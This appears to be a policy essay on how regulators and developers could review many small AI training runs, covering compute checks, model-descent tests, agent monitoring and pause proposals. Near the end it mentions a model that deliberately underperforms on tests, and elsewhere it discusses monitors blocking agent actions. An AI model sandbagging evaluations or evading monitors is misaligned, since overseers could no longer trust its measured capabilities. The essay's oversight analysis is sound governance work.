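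In September 2026 Anthropic proposed that developers report how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well they oversee their AI agents, and how they divide their compute.

For the first measure, Anthropic rates its research tasks on Epoch AI's automation scale. It found that Claude led 26% of the work. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, Claude "leads" a task if it can complete most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Under closer direction, Claude did at least large parts of the work on more than 90% of the research.

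Anthropic's oversight measure covers how much agent activity the company monitors, how quickly someone reviews it and how often the monitors raise an alarm. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic analysed over 30,000 agents running at once and more than a billion of their decisions. Its monitors blocked about one decision in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total. A slower system that checks records afterwards flags one or two cases in every 1,000.

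Anthropic calculated that 6% of its AI research and development compute went to safety work in the week of 13 to 20 July, though that week may not be typical. METR had planned to check how the company splits its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that check midway through the study, before METR had reached a conclusion.

None of these figures would reveal a sequence of small runs, because all three are company-wide totals. If a developer replaced one large run with 12 runs, each using a twelfth of the compute, the division of compute would look the same. A rising share of AI-led research might be a sign that new versions will come faster, but it wouldn't show how many there had been or which version each one started from.

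The records behind the oversight measure could be more useful than the measure itself. If AI agents take part in most research, they probably launch many of the training runs, and each launch should leave an entry in the monitoring logs. An embedded evaluator could compare those entries with the developer's list of runs. This comparison would miss runs that people launch by hand and runs launched by agents that the monitoring doesn't cover.

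### Checking compute against the hardware

The study by Erben and colleagues for the EU's Joint Research Centre treats checking a declared amount of compute and finding an undeclared run as separate problems. Its proposed methods include comparing two estimates of the same run, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters.

Suppose a developer declares an RL run of 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and the cluster's records show that the run occupied H100 chips for 20 million chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, those chips would have performed about 2.8 × 10^25 operations, over 50% more than declared. The developer might have left something out, but utilisation is often lower in RL, and at 25% the two figures agree. The reviewer should therefore ask for the measured utilisation before drawing a conclusion.

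Finding an undeclared run is much harder. Suppose the developer has 100,000 H100 chips, which gives it 876 million chip-hours a year, and declares runs with a total of 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP:

| Assumed utilisation | Chip-hours needed for the declared runs |
|---|---|
| 30% | 98 million |
| 40% | 74 million |
| 50% | 59 million |

A hidden run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 7 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation. That is far less than the 39-million-hour difference between the first and last rows, so the reviewer couldn't detect it from the totals. The declared runs also account for only about a tenth of the cluster's time. The rest might have gone to experiments, synthetic data or serving customers, and a hidden run could easily be mistaken for any of these.

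Records of individual jobs are more informative. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they hold, so that inspectors could later examine a sample and ask the developer to explain each one. If a hidden run takes a share f of the chip-hours and inspectors examine n randomly chosen ones, the chance of finding it is

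P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

The hidden run of 10^25 FLOP takes 0.8% of the year's chip-hours, so 300 samples would have a 91% chance of including it. This assumes that inspectors recognise an unlisted run when they see one and that the developer can't tamper with the snapshots. But the s1 fine-tune, which doubled a model's mathematics score, took only about 7 chip-hours. The same 300 samples would have roughly a 1 in 400,000 chance of finding a run that small.

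For small runs, employees are a better source of information than hardware monitoring. An engineer who trained a model knows the run took place, however little compute it used. Whistleblower protection can therefore help reviewers learn of some runs that monitoring misses, but only if the employee realises the run should have been on the list.

### Testing whether one model descends from another

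A reviewer with two models can also compare their weights to test whether one came from the other. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a fine-tuned model's weights remain very similar to the original's. Two models trained separately start from different random numbers and end up with unrelated weights, even if they learned from the same text.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), by Sally Zhu and colleagues, turns this into a statistical test. The order of the units inside a network's layers is arbitrary, so if two models are unrelated, shuffling one model's units shouldn't make it less similar to the other. The tester measures the similarity, then measures it again after many random shuffles. If none of 999 shuffled copies is as similar as the original, unrelated models would produce this result at most 1 time in 1,000. The researchers tried their tests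 on all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair. They also designed a version for cases where someone has rearranged the weights to hide the relationship.

That method requires the weights, but the test in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Ivica Nikolić and colleagues, 2025) needs only the models' answers. The tester gives two models the same prompts and checks whether they choose the same next token more often than unrelated models do. On two collections with more than 600 models in all, the test found 80 to 90% of the derived models, and 90 to 95% of the models it flagged as derived were.

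Suppose a reviewer checks 100 models, 20 of which descend from a particular base model. At 85% detection and 90% precision, the test would flag about 19 models, 17 of them correctly, and would miss three descendants. That is accurate enough to decide which models to investigate, but too unreliable to prove that a particular company broke a rule. The tested models had at most 4 billion parameters, so accuracy could differ for frontier models.

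Neither test can count the runs in a sequence. A reviewer could establish that version 4 descends from version 1 without learning whether one run or five came between them. The weights test can also miss distillation. A student trained from fresh random weights doesn't inherit the teacher's weights, so the test would correctly find the two models unrelated, even if the student had learned most of its abilities from the teacher.

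### Fine-tunes of open-weight models

Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can keep a complete record of what happens to them, and a reviewer will never hear about some fine-tunes. Anyone can download the weights, train them further and pass the result on, and most who do so don't take on a provider's duties under the EU's one-third test. Further training can also be cheap. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, the s1 run would have cost about $21.

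Some runs are easy to find because sites that host open models often show which base model an uploader started from. Uploaders can omit this or get it wrong, but descent tests work particularly well on these models because the base model's weights are public. A reviewer could use these tests to build a partial family tree and choose the most widely used or most capable versions to evaluate.

Public fine-tunes can also show that the original assessment was too optimistic. Suppose the developer trained a private worst-case version, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, and it scored 40% on a hacking test. If a public fine-tune later scores 50% with the same tools, the worst-case estimate was at least 10 points too low. The reviewer should then find out what the new training did differently and try the same method on other open models, since people may already be using it in private.

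A reviewer can do little about a dangerous fine-tune after it is published. Hosting sites can remove the file, but not the copies people have already downloaded. This makes the worst-case test before an open-weight model's release more important, and that test should include training the model on the outputs of stronger models. The developer of a closed model can correct a poor estimate by testing the next version before releasing it, but the developer of an open-weight model doesn't control when the next version appears.

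## How should a whole sequence be reviewed?

No law or company framework covers the whole review of a sequence of training runs, but most of the parts already exist. The procedure in the table combines them, though nobody has yet used it from start to finish. The reviewer would go through the steps before each planned run, and could be the developer's own safety team, an embedded evaluator or a regulator.

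| Step | What the reviewer does | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists every run since the last full assessment, with its starting weights, data and any teacher model | The AI Act's documentation duties |
| 2 | Adds up the compute | The European Commission's counting rules |
| 3 | Tests the current model and compares it with the last fully assessed one | Google DeepMind's framework |
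| 4 | Forecasts the gain from all training planned before the next test | Khatri and colleagues' RL curves, and OpenAI's worst-case training of gpt-oss |
| 5 | Compares the upper end of the forecast with the capability threshold | OpenAI's practice of assuming a model has crossed a threshold it can't rule out |
| 6 | Allows the run, allows it with conditions, requires a full assessment first, or stops it | The EU's Code of Practice for repeat assessments, and Amodei's checkpoints for stopping |

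Most existing rules apply to finished models, but this review comes before training because staff can start using a model internally as soon as training ends. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports a similar practice at OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September 2026 that the company now writes a "safety case" (an explicit argument that the work is safe enough) before any frontier RL run that it expects to raise capabilities meaningfully.

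The reviewer allows the run if the upper estimate is below the threshold, the model has gained little since its last full assessment, and the list of runs has no gaps. If the upper estimate is only just below the threshold, the reviewer can add conditions, such as a test halfway through the run. The reviewer requires a full assessment before the run if the upper estimate reaches the threshold, the model has gained more than a set amount since the last full assessment, or six months have passed since then.

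The reviewer stops the run if the full assessment shows that the model is likely to cross the threshold before its safeguards are ready, or if the developer can't explain where the starting weights came from. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes a similar checkpoint idea from Amodei, in which a developer would need evidence of specific safety properties before advancing or deploying a model that had reached a set capability level.

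### A model nine points below the threshold

Suppose a capability threshold corresponds to 160 points on an index. The current model scores 151, give or take 3. The last fully assessed model scored 148, and a gain of 4 points would trigger a new full assessment, but the gain so far is only 3. The developer expects its next run to add 5 points, give or take 4, so the central forecast is 156, which is 4 points below the threshold.

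The upper estimate depends on how the two errors combine:

- If they are independent, it is 156 + √(3² + 4²) = 161.
- If they add, it is 156 + 3 + 4 = 163.

Both figures are above 160, so the developer needs a full assessment before the run.

The errors are independent only if they have separate causes. If testers used poor prompts throughout, the current score would be too low, and the forecast gain might be too low as well, because the developer fitted its curve to scores from the same tests. The reviewer should therefore use 163 unless there is good evidence that the errors are independent.

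If these margins are 95% intervals and the errors are normally distributed, the model has about a 6% chance of ending up above 160 if the errors are independent and 13% if they add. Whether 6% justifies a delay depends on the danger. Delaying at 6% would be reasonable if the concern is help with biological weapons, but very cautious if it is minor fraud.

More testing of the current model wouldn't change the decision, because even if its score were exactly right, the upper estimate would be 156 + 4 = 160. Shortening the run helps more. If half the run adds 2.5 points, give or take 2, the upper estimate is 157.1 if the errors are independent and 158.5 if they add. The reviewer could allow that half on condition that the developer then stops and tests the model. If the model scored 155 at that point, the upper estimate for the second half would be at least 161, and the full assessment would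 be due.

The test in the middle replaces part of the forecast with a measurement, so the developer hasn't avoided a review just by splitting the run. Without that test, the reviewer would have to add the two halves together and would be back at 161 or 163. The forecast therefore has to cover all the training planned before the next test, however many runs the developer divides it into.

If every test understates the model's capabilities in the same way, the error carries over from one review to the next until a full assessment with better elicitation corrects it. Real thresholds also concern specific dangers, so the reviewer would repeat the calculation for each danger, using a separate test.

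### Splitting projects under European environmental law

Environmental regulators have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Directive 2011/92/EU requires authorities to assess the environmental effects of certain projects before approving them. Some large projects always need an assessment, but for many others, each country can set thresholds or decide case by case. This gives builders a reason to divide one large project into several small ones.

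Ireland required an assessment of peat extraction only for areas of at least 50 hectares. In *Commission v Ireland* (1999), the Court of Justice noted that no peat project had ever been assessed, even though small-scale extraction had become mechanised and much more intensive, and bogs were disappearing. The Court held that a country may not let projects escape assessment by being split up if their combined effects are likely to be significant. In 2008 it repeated the principle in a case about Madrid's M-30 ring road, which the city had rebuilt as separate projects.

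The directive also covers extensions. An extension large enough to meet a threshold by itself automatically needs an assessment. For a smaller one, the authority checks whether it could have significant effects, taking into account other existing and approved projects, whoever owns them. A comparable rule for AI would help with the three companies that each modify a model by less than a third, because the last company would have to account for what the first two had done.

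The comparison with environmental law fails in several ways. An inspector can add up hectares of lost bog and see the damage from the air, but gains in capability don't add up so neatly and a training run leaves nothing visible. No authority licenses training runs, whereas a builder needs consent before starting work. Environmental authorities have up to 90 days to decide whether a project needs an assessment, and an AI developer may release several versions in that time. An authority must consider the assessment but can still approve a damaging project. The law is therefore a good precedent for requiring a full assessment, but a weak one for stopping a run.

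### Approving a range of changes in advance

Makers of medical devices normally have to submit a new application to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a significant change, which is awkward for AI software that they want to retrain often. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. The maker can then make the changes in the plan without applying again.

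According to the FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices, finalised in December 2024, a plan has three parts. The maker describes the specific changes it intends to make. It explains how it will collect data, retrain the software, test it against fixed criteria and release the update. It also assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together, comparing the changed device with the original.

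The 2022 law also prevents a form of drift. Many makers get a device onto the US market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an earlier one. If the FDA authorised the earlier device with a change plan, the maker must compare the new device with the version authorised before any of the planned changes. In a review of AI models, the equivalent baseline is the last fully assessed model.

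An AI developer could propose a similar plan at the end of a full assessment. It might, for example, ask to continue RL on mathematics and ordinary programming for six months, as long as no version gained 4 or more index points or scored noticeably higher on any test of hazardous capabilities, and the training used no new teacher model. Versions within these limits would need only quick tests. The run in the worked case would exceed the limits, because it is expected to score 8 points above the last fully assessed model.

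Such a plan would be much harder to write for a general model than for a device. Software that looks for tumours in scans has one intended use, and its maker can check the answers against known diagnoses. A general model has no such limits, and training it on one task can change its performance on others in ways that nobody predicted, as Cheng and colleagues found with Qwen and Gemma. The usual worry with medical software is that a change will make it worse. A plan for a general model would need an upper limit on performance as well as a lower one, because a change could
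 improve a dangerous capability. The FDA's approval also concerns devices on the market, while an AI developer may use its strongest models only internally.

### What the 2026 proposals would do about small advances

In September 2026 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. On 30 November he followed this with five principles for legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives the details:

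- Developers would assess risks when they start training a new frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as before release.
- A government agency or licensed third party would test and audit models, and the authorities could block those that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Independent evaluators would have access close to that of employees.
- A substantially more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before its developer could use it to improve the next generation, and an agency could extend the wait.
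- The authorities could block the training or deployment of a model that reached a set capability level without matching safeguards.

Anthropic is already trying out a shorter wait. It will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making future models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). During that time, models that Anthropic considers safe for internal use can still help with safety and security research.

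On the same day, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for a limit on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limit would evolve, with safeguards in place before models reached each new threshold, but they give no figure for it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* points out that Pachocki's proposed loss limit, which Altman had endorsed, also lacked a starting value.

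| Proposal | What triggers it | Would many small advances trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before training | A new frontier model | Only if further training of an existing model can make it "new" |
| 60 to 90 days' wait | A substantially more capable model | Only if the comparison is with an old enough model |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | A model that advances the frontier | Yes, if Anthropic counts every advance |
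| Safeguards matched to capability | A set level of capability | Yes, if somebody tests in time |
| Altman and Brockman's limit | A level relative to people | Yes, unless the limit moves first |

The legal waiting period has the same weakness as other rules based on gains. Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması* quotes Amodei's wording, which refers to a frontier model with significantly higher capabilities. A developer could improve its models in small steps and use each version immediately to build the next. To prevent this, regulators would have to compare each model with the last one that had waited.

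Even if developers had to wait before using each new version for capability research, older models could still help build their successors. Suppose a developer finishes a new version every four weeks. With a 14-day wait, the newest model it can use for this research is always two to six weeks old. With a 90-day wait, it is about 13 to 17 weeks old. At 14 index points a year, capabilities advance about 3.5 points in 90 days, or about 7 at twice that pace. The wait would keep the research tools somewhat behind the frontier and give people time to study each model.

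An evolving limit could also drift. If OpenAI's limit rose by a few points whenever a new safeguard seemed to work, no single rise would look important, even if the limit ended up far above where it started. A reviewer would need to judge each rise against the last limit that had a full justification, just as with models.

Anthropic has decided to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, but this affects only one part of a sequence. Mynavi News reports that small-scale internal research continues. The delay also needn't prevent further RL on existing base models.

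### Cost, delay and false alarms

New versions can appear only weeks apart, so a developer that paused for every review could lose its place in the market. Lotz quotes Amodei as saying that six weeks is "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* adds that testing, evaluators and waiting periods cost a smaller company proportionally more than they cost Anthropic.

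Most versions wouldn't need a full assessment, though. A developer that gained about 1 point every four weeks would reach a 4-point trigger at every fourth version, and the other three would need only the list, the forecast and quick tests. Staff could also prepare data and RL tasks for the next run during the assessment. A smaller company with a model at 130 points would be 30 points below the threshold in the worked case, so it could space its full assessments much further apart. The burden would be greatest for companies close to the threshold, which are usually the ones with the most money. They would still lose some time, which a rival not covered by the rules could use to catch up.

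Most full assessments would also turn out to be false alarms. In the worked case, the chance of crossing the threshold is 6%, so about 16 of every 17 full assessments would come before a run that stayed below it. That rate may be acceptable if the alternative is to discover the seventeenth case after training, but it would be far too high if every alarm led to a shutdown.

The US government's treatment of Fable 5 in June 2026 shows what can go wrong. After reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone, and access returned 19 days later. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* describes a closed process and criteria that were never made public. Anthropic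 said other available models could do the same things, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. The government never disclosed a specific threat, so outsiders can't tell whether this was a false alarm.

Under the procedure in the table, an alarm would usually delay a planned run while customers kept using the existing model. The developer would know the threshold, the forecast and the allowance for error, and could dispute any of them. A government might still need emergency powers for a model already in use, but it could publish the criteria for using them beforehand.

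### Who applies the criteria?

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check its pauses. Outsiders never saw the original November date, the company decides when its security is good enough, and it alone decides what counts as safety research rather than capability research during the 14 days. The article accepts that something was probably postponed, because Anthropic told investors in its October stock market filing about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

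thezvi makes a related complaint about risk assessments. Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's law and keeps another as its own policy, which he takes as evidence that companies will write one document for the law and a different one "for real". He doubts that regulators could specify a risk report that a company determined to game it would find difficult.

In the worked case, the developer could game the review with a small exaggeration. If it claimed that its forecast was accurate to within 2 points instead of 4, the upper estimate with independent errors would fall from 161 to 159.6, and the run could go ahead without a full assessment.

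One step is to settle the comparison model, the tests, the trigger and the allowance for error before anyone sees the results. A reviewer can then check the developer's forecasting record. If the developer's 95% intervals are well calibrated, they should miss the true result about once in 20 forecasts. If they missed four of the last ten, the reviewer should widen them. This works only if the reviewer sees every forecast, including those that were wrong, so someone outside the developer needs continuing access.

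Political influence is harder to deal with. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in October 2026 was much weaker than Amodei's principles. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have let the government ask a judge to halt a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than a billion dollars in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. That test is especially unsuited to a sequence of small advances, because no single step is likely to make the danger look imminent. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who agrees with much of Amodei's essay but expects Anthropic to keep opposing strong legislation. He suggests writing a bill based on the essay to see whether the company supports it.

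### Regulating companies instead of models

It is hard to say when a model becomes a new one, but regulators could avoid the question by applying rules to companies instead. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed rules for the largest AI developers, identified by something like their annual spending on AI research and development. They argued that training compute had become a poor guide to which models matter, and that many of the risks come from how a company works as a whole.

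A continuing duty on a company to manage its risks suits sequences well, because the company can't escape it by dividing a large run into 12 small ones or by keeping a version internal. Anthropic's Risk Reports, which cover all its public models at once, already partly follow this approach, as do the revenue tests in California's and New York's laws.

However, a rule based on company size can miss capable models made by small firms, which may spend very little to fine-tune a strong open-weight model. It also doesn't settle which of a large company's many versions to assess in a given month. Regulators could therefore combine the two approaches, using company size to determine who must keep a list of runs and admit evaluators, and model capability to determine when a full assessment is due. They would still need a separate rule for small firms whose models come close to a threshold.

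### The case for a ban

Some critics think no such procedure would be enough. Common Dreams reports that in September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, argue that regulating models case by case is bound to fail because nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become. They fear that companies would continue as before, but with official approval. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI considers the 60-to-90-day waits "too fast" and says Amodei's proposals would still let the industry get dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement.

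Amodei replies that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and its benefits would be large. He also believes that developers can build it safely, and promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. thezvi points out that the concern about authoritarian states applies only if American companies pause alone, and asks whether Amodei would support a pause that included every relevant party. thezvi also says Amodei doesn't explain why he expects to notice in time if the technology can't be made safe.

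Westover and Sheffield's objection is strongest for dangers that tests handle badly, such as a model that deliberately underperforms. An upper estimate of 163 means little if the model scored 151 by holding back. The reviewer should therefore state in the approval which dangers the tests could detect, and shouldn't treat the approval as evidence about the rest.

A ban on superintelligence would need a threshold, and a developer could approach it in small steps. Regulators would have to know which runs had taken place, how far the latest model was from the threshold, and how much the next run might add. A pause on all advanced training would make most of these measurements unnecessary. Compliance would be fairly easy to check for large pretraining runs, but much harder for fine-tunes as small as s1.
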